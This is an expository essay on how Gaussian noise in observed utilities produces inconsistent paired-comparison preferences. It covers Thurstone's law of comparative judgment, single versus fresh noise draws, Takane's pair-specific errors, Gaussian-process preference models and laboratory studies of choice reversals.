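# Gaussian noise in observed utilities and the inconsistent preferences it produces

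## Preferences, utilities and the Gaussian noise model

In a paired comparison, a person says which of two options is better. Collecting many of these comparisons is one of the older ways to find out what someone values. Psychologists have used them to scale handwriting samples and the felt heaviness of weights, economists to study consumers, and machine-learning researchers to train language models on human feedback. The usual aim is to infer a utility for each option, a number that is higher for options the person likes better.

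But someone asked to choose between two similar flats on Monday and again on Thursday may give different answers. A common model attributes this to noise. It gives each option a fixed true utility and adds a random Gaussian (bell-curve) error, and the person chooses the option with the higher total. Such a person can contradict herself, or prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even though her underlying values are orderly. To work out when and how often noise does this, we first need to define "orderly".

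### Two conditions on a preference

Write x ≻ y for "x is better than y", as stated by one person. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, follow the standard textbook definition, under which ≻ is a strict preference if it has two properties:

- Asymmetry: if x ≻ y, then not y ≻ x.
- Negative transitivity: if x ≻ y, then for every third option z, either x ≻ z or z ≻ y (or both).

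Asymmetry only means that two things cannot each be better than the other. Negative transitivity is less obvious, and its name makes more sense in a second form: if x is not better than z, and z is not better than y, then x is not better than y. This is ordinary transitivity applied to "is not better than". The two forms are equivalent because if x is better than y, the two premises of the second form cannot both be true, so either x is better than z or z is better than y, which is the first form.

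We can picture preferences as heights on a vertical line, with tea above water. If juice is not below tea, it is at least as high as tea and therefore above water. So juice cannot be both "not worse than tea" and "not better than water". Negative transitivity requires the same of every third option.

Together, asymmetry and negative transitivity imply ordinary transitivity. Suppose x ≻ y and y ≻ z. Negative transitivity, applied to x ≻ y with z as the third option, gives x ≻ z or z ≻ y. Since y ≻ z, asymmetry rules out z ≻ y, so x ≻ z. A strict preference therefore never contains a cycle of three answers x ≻ y, y ≻ z, z ≻ x.

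The converse is false, and the standard counterexample involves no error. Someone who likes a warm room but cannot feel a difference of half a degree prefers 19 °C to 18 °C, but does not prefer 19 °C to 18.5 °C or 18.5 °C to 18 °C. Her preferences are asymmetric and transitive, but not negatively transitive. In 1956 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce modelled people like her with a threshold, the just noticeable difference, which the gap in utility has to exceed before they state a preference.

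### When a utility exists

A utility function u represents the relation ≻ if x ≻ y holds exactly when u(x) > u(y). On a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if ≻ is asymmetric and negatively transitive.

For one direction, if the preferences come from numerical utilities, u(x) > u(y) rules out u(y) > u(x), and any third utility must be below u(x) or above u(y). For the other direction, we can define u(x) as the number of options to which x is preferred.

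If x ≻ y, then x beats y and, by transitivity, everything that y beats, so u(x), the number of options x beats, is larger than u(y). If neither beats the other, then for any z that x beats, negative transitivity implies that either x ≻ y or y ≻ z. The first is false, so y beats z too. The same argument works with x and y swapped, so x and y beat the same options and u(x) = u(y).

The result also holds for an infinite set of options if grouping indifferent options together leaves countably many groups. *On the Preference Relations with Negatively Transitive Asymmetric Part. I* (2013) cites a proof of this version in a monograph by the decision theorist Peter Fishburn. With uncountably many groups, the result needs extra conditions. A survey or a labelling task has finitely many options, so the finite version is enough here.

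The theorem does not determine a unique u, because any increasing transformation of u represents the same preferences. The utilities 2, 1, 0 and 100, 1, 0, for example, describe the same person. Economists call such a utility ordinal because only the order of the numbers matters, so it makes no sense to ask whether she likes the first option *much* more than the second. In the noise model, the sizes of the differences matter too.

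### The noise model and its choice probability

Benavoli and Azzimonti list three common reasons why stated preferences break the two conditions: a limit of discernibility like the one above, several conflicting utilities inside one person, and additive noise. Under the third, the person compares observed utilities

o(x) = u(x) + v,

where v is a Gaussian error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, independent from option to option. She states x ≻ y when o(x) > o(y).

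How likely is that? Write v_x and v_y for the two errors. The condition o(x) > o(y) is

u(x) + v_x > u(y) + v_y,

and if we collect the random parts on one side it becomes

v_y − v_x < u(x) − u(y).

The left side is a difference of two independent Gaussians, so it is Gaussian as well, with mean zero. Its variance is the *sum* of the two variances, σ² + σ² = 2σ², because subtracting an independent error adds uncertainty just as adding one does. Its standard deviation is therefore √2 σ. Dividing both sides by √2 σ turns the left side into a standard normal variable, and the probability that such a variable falls below a given number is what the function Φ, the standard normal distribution function, tells us. So

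P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (u(x) − u(y)) / (√2 σ) ).

If the two utilities are equal the probability is one half. As the gap grows it climbs towards 1 without ever getting there. An exact tie between observed utilities has probability zero, so she always has an answer, and P(x ≻ y) and P(y ≻ x) add up to 1. (Noise with a Gumbel distribution in place of the Gaussian leads to a logistic curve and to the Bradley–Terry model, which is the more usual choice for reward models.)

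Papers differ on whether the formula includes the √2, which often causes confusion. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023), in *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, write the probability as Φ((u(x) − u(y)) / σ), with no √2. Their σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the difference between the two utilities, while σ here is the standard deviation of the noise on one option. With a utility gap of 1 and σ = 1, the probability is 0.841 without the √2 and 0.760 with it, so using a σ from one paper in a formula that follows the other convention gives wrong probabilities.

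The running example has three options, a, b and c, with true utilities 2, 1 and 0, and σ = 1. Neighbouring options differ in utility by 1, so P(a ≻ b) = P(b ≻ c) = Φ(1/√2) = 0.760. Options a and c differ by 2, so P(a ≻ c) = Φ(2/√2) = 0.921. About one answer in four between neighbours goes against the true order, and about one in thirteen between a and c. Other noise levels give the following probabilities.

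| σ | P(a ≻ b) and P(b ≻ c) | P(a ≻ c) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.921 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.921 |
| 2 | 0.638 | 0.760 |

The same probabilities appear in different places because they depend only on the ratio of the gap to σ. Halving the noise has the same effect as doubling every gap. As σ approaches zero, each probability approaches 0 or 1, as for the noiseless person in the theorem.

Utilities of 100, 1 and 0 would give the same ordering as 2, 1 and 0, but with σ = 1 they would make P(a ≻ b) practically 1. The size of a gap now affects how often the person gets the pair "wrong", which we can observe. The zero point and the unit are still arbitrary, because adding a constant to every utility changes nothing, and neither does multiplying the utilities and σ by the same factor. All the information beyond the ordering comes from the noise and from what we assume about its shape.

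### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

The model goes back to *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) by Louis L. Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago. Thurstone started from the fact that an observer who judges the same pair on successive occasions gives different answers. He concluded that the inner response to a stimulus, which he called the discriminal process, fluctuates from one occasion to the next. The most common response to a stimulus is its scale value S, which corresponds to u, and the spread around it is its discriminal dispersion, which corresponds to σ.

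In its full form the law allows each stimulus its own dispersion and lets the two fluctuations in one judgment be correlated:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

Here r is the correlation and x₁₂ is the proportion of "1 is better than 2" judgments, converted into standard deviations of a normal curve. The equation inverts the choice probability formula, using observed frequencies to calculate a distance.

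The full form has too many unknowns to solve if every pair can have its own correlation, so Thurstone set out five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. Case I holds r constant for a single observer. Case II applies the same equation to a group in which each person judges each pair once. Case III sets the correlation to zero, Case IV adds that the dispersions do not differ much, and Case V assumes they are all equal. With the common dispersion as the unit, Case V reduces to S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 x₁₂, where 1.4142 is the √2 from the derivation above. In the running example, a proportion of 0.760 corresponds to 0.707 standard deviations, and 0.707 × 1.4142 recovers the gap of 1 between a and b.

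The standard Gaussian noise model is Case V, the simplest of Thurstone's five cases. He thought it good enough for "rather coarse scaling" but warned against assuming equal dispersions without an experimental test. Suppose c is a more ambiguous option, with a dispersion of 3, while a and b keep theirs at 1. The gap between b and c is still 1, but the standard deviation of the difference is now √10, and P(b ≻ c) falls from 0.760 to 0.624. Someone who applied Case V to those frequencies would wrongly conclude that b and c are closer together than a and b. Thurstone made the general point in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* that equal differences are equally often noticed only when the dispersions are equal.

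The assumption that errors are uncorrelated can fail too. Thurstone's example was a judge in a generous mood, who sees a little more excellence than usual in both handwriting specimens. The shared error cancels when she compares them. With a correlation of one half between the errors on a and b, P(a ≻ b) would rise from 0.760 to 0.841. Contrast effects, in which a fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse, instead make the correlation negative and exaggerate the scale distance.

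Thurstone defined the psychological scale as the spacing of stimuli that makes the fluctuations normal. He noted that this definition could fail a test, because the distance between two stimuli should be the same whichever third stimulus serves as the standard. *Psychophysical Analysis*, the 1927 paper with the derivation, reports that most of his distributions were reasonably close to normal, but that the normal curve did not apply to certain stimuli. The Gaussian assumption therefore seems to be a convenient choice with testable consequences, and it is not guaranteed to suit a new kind of option.

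The same paper describes the experimenters' convention of calling a difference noticeable if observers judged it correctly 75 per cent of the time. With equal dispersions, this requires a gap of 0.674 × √2 σ, or about 0.95 σ, so the distance from a to b in the running example is roughly one just noticeable difference.

### What "true utility" means

The noise described so far can be interpreted in two quite different ways. In the first, the person has a fixed valuation of each option, and the noise is an error in observing it, caused by something like haste, a blurred picture or a slip of attention. In the second, the valuation itself changes, so she really does like b better than a on some days, and o(x) is what x is worth to her at that moment.

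Both readings go back to Thurstone. He wrote of a process that fluctuates, which suggests the second, and put the word "true" in quotation marks when he applied it to the average distance over several hundred judgments. Yet he also called the dispersion a "subjective observational error". Benavoli and Azzimonti introduce the noise as disturbances or measurement errors, but illustrate it with a woman choosing room temperatures in a house where draughts perturb her utility. This example fits the second reading, because a draught changes how comfortable 19 °C is rather than making her misjudge it.

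Both readings give the same choice probabilities, so counts of paired comparisons cannot decide between them. The readings differ in what u means. If the noise is error, u(a) = 2 is true of her at every moment, and the answer b ≻ a is a mistake. If her valuation fluctuates, u(a) = 2 is an average that depends on which occasions are included, and none of her answers need be mistakes.

Overriding her answers in favour of the "true" utilities helps her if the noise is error and harms her if her valuation really fluctuates. Suppose we offer her a or b many times, immediately give her whichever she names, and treat utilities as quantities that can be averaged. If the noise is error, she gets b 24 per cent of the time, although a would always be better for her, and the average utility of what she receives is 0.760 × 2 + 0.240 × 1 = 1.76. Ignoring her answers and always giving her a would yield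 2. If her valuation really fluctuates, always giving her a still yields 2 on average, but following her answers yields 2.20, because she always names the option worth more to her at that moment.

Evidence from outside the comparisons can sometimes help. Thurstone suggested that practice shrinks an observer's dispersion while the two lights she is comparing seem about as bright to her as before, as one would expect if much of the noise were error. It is much less clear that practice would have the same effect on preferences between flats or meals. In Case II, the spread also includes disagreement between people. Thurstone thought it safe to assume a normal curve for a group only if the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features. The resulting "true utility" describes the group and may not match that of anyone in it.

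## Why it matters when the noise is drawn

The formula for the choice probability covers one comparison, but inconsistency involves more than one answer. To tell whether noise makes a person inconsistent, we need to know how the errors behind one answer relate to those behind the next. The formula does not specify this, and papers that use it often don't either.

### The usual argument and its missing premise

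The argument from noise to inconsistency usually runs as follows:

1. Observed utilities are noisy: o(x) = u(x) + v.
2. Answers follow observed utilities: the person states x ≻ y when o(x) > o(y).
3. Therefore her answers can violate asymmetry, negative transitivity or both.

Benavoli and Azzimonti twice argue from noise to inconsistency. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt, in *Structural Equation Modeling of Paired-Comparison and Ranking Data*, argue in the opposite direction. They start by observing that people do not always give the same answer when they see a pair again, and that some people choose B over A, A over C and then C over B. They then present Thurstone's random utilities as a way to account for both.

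But the conclusion does not follow from the two premises. Suppose each option gets one error, and the person keeps that error in every comparison (a single draw). Then o assigns one fixed number to each option, and both conditions hold:

- Asymmetry: if o(x) > o(y), then o(y) > o(x) is false.
- Negative transitivity: if o(x) > o(y), then o(z) is either below o(x), so x ≻ z, or at least as high as o(x) and therefore above o(y), so z ≻ y.

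This is the easy half of the theorem about utility functions, with o in place of u. The proof doesn't require the noise to be Gaussian, independent or small. If the errors were a hundred times larger than the gaps in utility, her answers would still form a consistent ranking, although the errors would mostly determine the order.

The argument works only if the errors change from one comparison to the next. When the noise is drawn again for each comparison, o(b) has a different value each time, so no single function determines all the answers.

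In the running example, where a, b and c have utilities 2, 1 and 0 and σ = 1, it takes only modest errors to produce a cycle:

| Comparison | Errors | Observed utilities | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | −0.8 on a, +0.5 on b | 1.2 and 1.5 | b ≻ a |
| a and c | +0.3 on a, −0.2 on c | 2.3 and −0.2 | a ≻ c |
| b and c | −0.4 on b, +0.9 on c | 0.6 and 0.9 | c ≻ b |

Every error here is smaller than one standard deviation. The cycle is possible only because errors change between comparisons, though a change on one option is enough. If a kept its −0.8 and c its +0.9 throughout, the new error on b would still produce the same three answers.

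A single draw therefore always gives her a consistent ranking, but that ranking can easily be wrong. In the running example, it matches the true order a, b, c with probability 0.536. In the other 46 per cent of cases, at least one pair is the wrong way round, and the error can't be detected from her answers.

What a consistency check can show depends on when the noise is drawn. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt count such checks among the advantages of paired comparisons, and write that consistent answers justify much greater confidence in the measurements. That is reasonable if new noise is drawn for each comparison. If the noise is drawn only once for each item, the check cannot detect it, because even someone whose true utilities for three items are equal would give perfectly consistent answers.

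### Same choice probabilities, different patterns of answers

Single and fresh draws give the same choice probability for every pair, because each comparison involves two independent errors with standard deviation σ whether or not the person reuses them. The two schemes differ in the probability of *combinations* of answers.

Take the comparisons of x with y and of x with z. Under a single draw, the differences in observed utility are

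o(x) − o(y) = u(x) − u(y) + v_x − v_y,

o(x) − o(z) = u(x) − u(z) + v_x − v_z.

If the noise is drawn once per option, the same error v_x appears when we compare x with y and x with z. The covariance of the two observed utility differences is therefore the variance of v_x, which is σ². Each difference has variance 2σ², so their correlation is σ²/(2σ²) = 1/2. If we compare x with y and then y with z, the shared error v_y enters with opposite signs and the correlation is −1/2. Comparisons with no option in common are uncorrelated. If the noise is drawn again for each comparison, all of these correlations are zero.

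If all the utilities are equal, for example, then under a single draw x beats both y and z exactly when x has the largest of the three errors, which by symmetry has probability 1/3. Under fresh draws the two comparisons are independent, so the probability is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The probability is higher under a single draw because x's win against y suggests that v_x was high, which raises its chance of beating z from 1/2 to 2/3. The chain x ≻ y and y ≻ z is instead less likely under a single draw, with probability 1/6 compared with 1/4 under fresh draws.

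The gap widens quickly with more options. An option with six equally good rivals beats all of them with probability 1/7 if the noise is drawn once per option, but only 1/64 if it is drawn again for each comparison.

The utilities in the running example differ. Three comparisons (a with b, b with c, and a with c) can produce eight patterns of answers, six of which correspond to rankings.

| Ranking implied by the answers | Single draw | Fresh draws |
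|---|---|---|
| a, b, c (the true order) | 0.536 | 0.533 |
| a, c, b | 0.193 | 0.168 |
| b, a, c | 0.193 | 0.168 |
| b, c, a | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| c, a, b | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| c, b, a | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| None (the answers form a cycle) | 0 | 0.098 |

The completely correct pattern is almost equally likely in both columns, but the mistakes differ. Under fresh draws, about a fifth of the incorrect patterns are cycles, which anyone can recognise as a problem without knowing the true utilities. Under a single draw, every incorrect pattern could be someone's real preferences. The worst option, c, wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.047 under a single draw and 0.019 under fresh draws, so a single draw is about two and a half times as likely to make c look like the favourite.

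We therefore cannot tell which scheme produced a table that counts, across many people, how often each option beat each other option. We would need to know how each person's answers relate to one another, and the totals leave that out.

### How two Gaussian process models treat the noise

Two works on learning preferences assume the same Gaussian noise and the same choice probability but differ on when the noise is drawn. Both use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, to describe what the utility function might look like before any answers come in.

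In *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Chu and Ghahramani (2005) write that "we could assume the latent functions are contaminated with Gaussian noise". Their latent function is the utility function u. For each comparison, they add a separate error to each option's utility and average over all the values the two errors could take, which gives the choice probability with its √2. They then multiply these probabilities across comparisons to get the probability of the whole set of answers.

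The multiplication is correct if every comparison has its own errors, or if no option appears in more than one comparison. Otherwise it leaves out the correlation of 1/2. Chu and Ghahramani introduce the assumption of fresh draws for each comparison only by taking the product. They do not list it as an assumption, and their description of noise on the options' latent values would fit a single draw per option just as well.

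Benavoli and Azzimonti cite that paper for the additive noise model, but they reject multiplying the choice probabilities. They point out that the joint probability of the answers x ≻ y and x ≻ z differs from the product of their separate probabilities because both answers involve the noise v_x. Their model therefore has one error per option. Given the utilities and the errors, it assigns probability 1 to the answers if they all agree with o(x) = u(x) + v_x, and 0 otherwise.

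This is a single draw, and by the proof above it excludes every violation of the two conditions. Suppose the data contain both a ≻ b and b ≻ a. In the running example, Chu and Ghahramani's product gives this pair of answers the probability 0.760 × 0.240 = 0.182. In Benavoli and Azzimonti's noise model the probability is zero for every possible u and every possible set of errors, so Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. They say their model for perfectly consistent preferences works provided that the preferences satisfy asymmetry and negative transitivity. The noise model, which they note has a similar structure, is subject to the same condition.

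Yet they introduce it by remarking that noise can make preferences violate asymmetry, negative transitivity or both. The remark has two charitable readings.

The remark could mean that her answers can conflict with her true utilities, as when she states b ≻ a although u(a) > u(b). A single draw can produce such mistakes about u, but the preferences she states still satisfy both conditions.

The remark could also be about answers from several draws of the noise. In Benavoli and Azzimonti's example, the draughts come and go, so the woman's answers on a still evening can contradict her answers on a windy one. This reading seems more natural, since they list noise among the reasons why preferences may be irrational, meaning that they break the two conditions. On this reading, the remark is true of noisy utilities in general but not of the model that follows it.

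The paper's illustration confirms that the model needs a single draw of noise for each temperature. It uses one error for each whole temperature from 10 to 25 °C, then derives 80 pairwise preferences from the 16 observed utilities without repeating a pair. None of these preferences can contradict the others. They contain only 16 errors, but the product likelihood treats them as 80 independent pieces of evidence, so a model that uses it fits some of the noise as if it were utility.

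The two likelihoods are equivalent if each object takes part in only one comparison. Benavoli and Azzimonti add this condition in parentheses to a slightly confusing statement in the same passage, that the likelihoods are equivalent if the pairs in the data are unique. Unique pairs are not enough, because the 80 pairs in the example were unique and the two models gave different results.

### Thurstone's model and Takane's repair

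Psychometricians ran into the same problem when they had data that their model ruled out. In a multiple judgment experiment, each respondent judges every pair. With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and two possible answers to each, so there are 2^(n(n − 1)/2) possible patterns of answers. Only n! of them correspond to a ranking.

| Options | Pairs | Possible patterns | Patterns that form a ranking |
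|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 |
| 7 | 21 | 2,097,152 | 5,040 |

Maydeu-Olivares, in *Thurstonian covariance and correlation structures for multiple judgment paired comparison data*, explains that Thurstone's model gives probability zero to every pattern that does not form a ranking. With four options that means 40 of the 64 patterns. His argument uses the covariance matrix of the differences in utility, which has rank n − 1. In plainer terms, four options have six differences, but three of those differences are enough to calculate the rest. For example,

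o(a) − o(c) = [o(a) − o(b)] + [o(b) − o(c)],

so if a beats b and b beats c, the left side has to be positive and a beats c as well. Benavoli and Azzimonti use the same rank argument later in their tutorial, to show that preferences derived from a utility function cannot break the two conditions. It works equally well with observed utilities in place of true ones.

In this version of the model, utilities vary across respondents, but each respondent's utilities are drawn once and used for the whole questionnaire. One cycle in one respondent's answers therefore makes the probability of the entire data set zero. Maydeu-Olivares concludes that the model is not plausible for this kind of experiment, although it may suit rankings.

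Rankings are different because the task prevents cycles. Someone who orders four cars from best to worst implicitly answers six paired comparisons, and those answers must be consistent, however unstable her judgment was. As Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt note, a researcher can always convert a ranking into paired comparisons but cannot always do the reverse. Comparisons derived from a ranking therefore look as if the noise was drawn only once, whether or not it was.

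In 1987 the psychometrician Yoshio Takane proposed a repair, which adds a pair-specific error to each comparison. The person now states x ≻ y when

o(x) − o(y) + e_xy > 0,

where e_xy is a Gaussian error with mean zero that belongs to this pair alone. It is independent of the errors for other pairs and of the utilities. If it is large enough to reverse the sign of the difference, it reverses the answer to this one question and leaves the others as they were. Every pattern now has a positive probability. If all the pair-specific errors have variance zero, the answers are, as Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt put it, "effectively rankings". An intermediate version by Maydeu-Olivares (2001), in *Limited Information Estimation and Testing of Thurstonian Models for Paired Comparison Data*, allows some of the patterns that do not form a ranking, but not all of them.

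The Thurstone–Takane model includes both of the schemes from the start of this section as extreme cases. Suppose the errors on the options are independent with variance σ², and the pair-specific errors have variance ω². Then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (u(x) − u(y)) / √(2σ² + ω²) ),

and two comparisons that pit the same option against different rivals have the correlation

σ² / (2σ² + ω²).

With ω = 0 this is the single draw and the correlation is 1/2. At the other extreme, the person draws new errors v_x and v_y for every comparison. Their difference v_x − v_y then belongs to that comparison only, so it is a pair-specific error with variance 2σ². No lasting error on the options remains, and the correlation is zero. The choice probability depends on the noise only through its total variance 2σ² + ω², so the frequencies for single pairs cannot separate the two kinds of noise.

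Each respondent's answers to several questions, taken together, can show whether the noise is drawn once or again for each question, and the few available data sets suggest that real respondents fall between these extremes. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt asked 294 Spanish undergraduates which car they would rather buy in each of the 21 pairs formed from seven compact cars. They estimated the variance of the pair-specific errors at 0.29, with a standard error of 0.04, so a pure single draw does not fit. On the same scale, the difference in utility between the Citroën AX and the Volkswagen Polo had a variance of 2 across students. The pair-specific error therefore made up 0.29/2.29, or about an eighth, of the total variance for that pair. The rest came from differences between students that persisted through all 21 questions.

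In the car study, the pair-specific errors seemed to be about equally large for all pairs, but this is not always so. Maydeu-Olivares also analysed the answers of 580 police trainees in Catalonia, who had to say which of two adjectives described them better (competent or orderly, for example). A model with equal error variances fitted these data poorly. When he let the variances differ, the estimates ranged from 0.25 (standard error 0.26) to 4.45 (standard error 1.83). These estimates are imprecise, but some pairs of adjectives do appear to have been much noisier than others. Fresh draws with one common σ could not reproduce this, since they give every pair the same variance.

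### One draw per session or per annotator

How long an error lasts depends on what causes it. A slip of the finger affects one answer. Tiredness or a draught may last for an evening, and a misunderstanding of the instructions may affect every answer an annotator (a person paid to compare options) gives. A flattering photograph of a flat can last even longer, because every annotator who judges the flat sees the same picture. If that were the only source of noise, the annotators could agree perfectly and all be wrong about the flat.

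If a person's errors are drawn anew for each session and stay fixed within it, her answers within a session form a ranking, but answers from different sessions can contradict each other. The mathematics is the same if each annotator's errors are drawn once and stay fixed.

Pooled answers can then be inconsistent although nobody's own answers are. Imagine three annotators with these rankings:

- Annotator 1: a, b, c
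- Annotator 2: b, c, a
- Annotator 3: c, a, b

Two of the three annotators prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, known in voting theory as Condorcet's paradox, even though each annotator's own preferences satisfy asymmetry and negative transitivity. A researcher who sees only the pooled answers might wrongly conclude that the annotators were careless.

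How the researcher distributes the questions also matters, even when the annotators and their errors are the same. If each annotator answers all three comparisons in the running example, with one draw per annotator, no annotator produces a cycle. If three different annotators answer one comparison each, the errors are independent across comparisons, and the answers follow the fresh-draw column of the table exactly, including the 0.098 probability of a cycle. Most designs fall between these two, with each annotator judging a handful of pairs. Answers are correlated when they share both an annotator and an option, and independent when they come from different annotators.

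If each annotator's noise is drawn once and stays fixed, the "noise" includes disagreement between people, as in Thurstone's Case II. A researcher who wants to know the group's average preference can reasonably treat one annotator's lasting fondness for b as noise, but someone choosing a flat for that annotator should not.

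## Contradictory answers to the same comparison

A person must give at least two answers about the same pair to violate asymmetry. If we ask once and require a choice, she names only one option, so she cannot contradict herself, however noisy her judgment was.

A data set can therefore contain errors but no contradictions. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulate a woman who compares 19 pairs of room temperatures, with a separate chance of error in each answer. Two of her answers, preferring 15 °C to 19 °C and 21 °C to 19 °C, go against her true utilities. But no pair appears twice, so her answers cannot violate asymmetry, and they happen to contain no cycle.

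### How often two answers disagree

Suppose we ask about the same pair twice and the noise is new each time (fresh draws). Write p for the choice probability P(x ≻ y). She can choose x and then y, with probability p(1 − p), or y and then x, with the same probability. So

P(two answers disagree) = 2p(1 − p).

If we ask m times, she avoids contradicting herself only by choosing x every time, with probability p^m, or y every time, with probability (1 − p)^m. The probability of at least one contradiction is therefore

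1 − p^m − (1 − p)^m.

| Utility gap | p | Two answers | Three answers | Five answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 1σ | 0.760 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 2σ | 0.921 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| 3σ | 0.983 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Under a single draw, every entry in the last three columns would be zero.

In the running example, a and b are one σ apart. Each answer about them is wrong with probability 0.24, but two answers disagree with probability 0.36, because either could be the wrong one. Both answers are wrong about 6 per cent of the time, so agreement does not guarantee accuracy.

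We learn less from a contradiction the more times we ask the same question. According to Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, the finding that people change their answers goes back to a 1969 experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky, who showed subjects 10 pairs of gambles 20 times each. A large fraction of them gave different answers to the same question. With 20 answers, even a gap of 2σ produces at least one contradiction with probability 0.81, so requiring subjects never to contradict themselves is a very demanding test of consistency.

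Experiments with three repeats are easy to compare with those with two. If a person's three answers are not all the same, exactly two of the three possible pairs of answers disagree. The average rate of disagreement between two answers is therefore two-thirds of the share of people who gave mixed answers, whatever causes the reversals.

### Repeated choices in the laboratory

Camerer (1989), in *An Experimental Test of Several Generalized Utility Theories*, tested which of several economic theories best describes choices between gambles. To measure how reliable the choices were, he gave MBA students at Wharton 12 pairs of gambles and repeated one pair. Of 348 students, 31.6 per cent reversed their preference, which he called "distressingly close to the 50%" that random choice would produce. Playing a gamble for real money made no difference to the rate.

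If every student had faced the same utility gap, a reversal rate of 31.6 per cent would imply a gap of about 1.2σ. But the rate would be the same if the students had chosen at random in 63 per cent of the comparisons and been certain about the rest. Camerer's students could not say that they were indifferent, so he attributed the reversals partly to errors and partly to random switching between gambles they liked equally.

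Reversals were rarer when students saw the same pair again sooner. The rate was 24.1 per cent for the 112 students who saw at most three other pairs in between, which implies about 35 per cent for everyone else. Of the 30 students who saw the same pair twice in succession, four reversed their answer. That is 13.3 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 5 to 30 per cent.

Fresh draws do not predict this pattern, because the noise would be new each time however close together the questions were. Camerer took it as a sign that poor memory contributes to the reversals. Alternatively, the errors themselves may last for a while. If two options have equal utilities, and the difference between their errors has correlation ρ from one occasion to the next, the two answers disagree with probability arccos(ρ)/π. This is one half for fresh draws (ρ = 0), one third when ρ = 0.5, and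 zero for a single draw (ρ = 1). Memory and lasting errors both make answers given close together look more reliable, so a reversal rate means little unless we know how far apart the questions were.

Camerer also let 80 students change their choices after a random draw had selected the pair they would play for money, and only two did. Inviting people to revise an answer is evidently a very different test from asking the question again, and it would make them look far more consistent than they are.

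With one repeat per student, Camerer could estimate a reversal rate for the group but not for any individual. Orme and Hey (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked the same 100 pairwise questions on two separate occasions. With 100 repeated pairs, an individual reversal rate of 30 per cent has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, small enough to tell a careful subject from an erratic one.

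The noise model also assumes that σ stays constant across questions. Hey (2001), in *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*, tested whether noise decreases with experience and repetition. It decreased for some subjects but remained high for others. For the subjects who improved, a σ estimated from their early answers would overstate the noise in their later ones.

### Changing an answer on purpose

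People may also change their answers deliberately, though we have so far treated reversals as accidents. Agranov and Ortoleva designed an experiment to test whether they do.

In one experiment, 80 undergraduates in Los Angeles chose between lotteries whose prizes depended on the roll of a four-sided die. In one part, they answered the same ten questions several times, far apart and without being warned of the repeats. In a later part, they answered seven of the questions three times in a row, and were told about this in advance. At the end, the experimenters picked one round at random from the two parts and paid out the lottery the subject had chosen in it.

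When the repeats were far apart, 90 per cent of the subjects gave inconsistent answers to at least one question, and 71 per cent still did when the repeats came in a row. Almost all of the inconsistency was in four "hard" questions, in which neither lottery was clearly better. On each hard question, between 39 and 51 per cent of subjects gave mixed answers to distant repeats, and between 33 and 48 per cent did to consecutive ones. By the two-thirds rule, two answers to a hard question disagreed roughly 30 per cent of the time for distant repeats, which is close to Camerer's rate. The figure for consecutive repeats was about 27 per cent, so announcing the repeats made surprisingly little difference.

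This is hard to reconcile with the view that the noise is error, because a subject who has just compared two lotteries, and knows that the same question is about to return, can repeat her answer. Agranov and Ortoleva tested two models in which subjects do this. In one, a person's utility function varies over time but stays fixed during repeats in a row. In the other, she accumulates noisy evidence until it clearly favours one option, and collects no more if the question returns immediately. Both models predict that subjects will sometimes change their answers when the repeats are far apart, but never when they are in a row. Only 23 per cent of the subjects behaved that way, while 61 per cent were inconsistent in both cases.

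Agranov and Ortoleva think that most of these subjects randomised on purpose. Suppose someone can't decide between two ways of valuing lotteries. By one, lottery x is worth 10 and lottery y is worth 2, and by the other it is the reverse. If she is cautious and judges each option by its worst valuation, x and y are each worth 2 to her. A coin flip between them is worth 6 by either valuation, so she prefers the coin flip to both. (Agranov and Ortoleva's model uses certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that are as good as each lottery, but the logic is the same.) Since only one randomly chosen round pays out, choosing x in some rounds and y in others gives her the mixture she wants.

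Her answers include both x ≻ y and y ≻ x, but neither is a mistake, and neither means that she likes one option better than the other. If we fit the Gaussian model to these answers, her hedging will appear as a small utility gap or a large σ.

Two further results support this explanation. On some questions, subjects could pay one token, worth five cents, to have a simulated coin choose for them, and 29 per cent did so at least once. In a questionnaire at the end, 79 per cent of those who had changed their answers when a question was repeated in a row said that they had done so deliberately, usually to hedge or diversify. The coin result is stronger evidence because subjects paid real money, whereas the explanations people give afterwards for their own behaviour aren't very reliable.

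Subjects also gave mixed answers when the choices involved no risk. In two short follow-up experiments, 34 per cent did so on a repeated question about receiving money at different times, and 42 per cent did so on one about dividing money between participants.

### Can noise explain the reversals after all?

The answer depends partly on which of the two readings of "true utility" we adopt. Knowing that a question will return gives her a good reason to repeat her answer if the noise is an error in observing a fixed value, but not if the valuation itself fluctuates, because she may then want x now and y half a minute later. Agranov and Ortoleva concede that their data do not rule out new utility shocks for consecutive questions that the subject knows are identical, so their test excludes random utility only if we assume that utility stays fixed across consecutive repeats.

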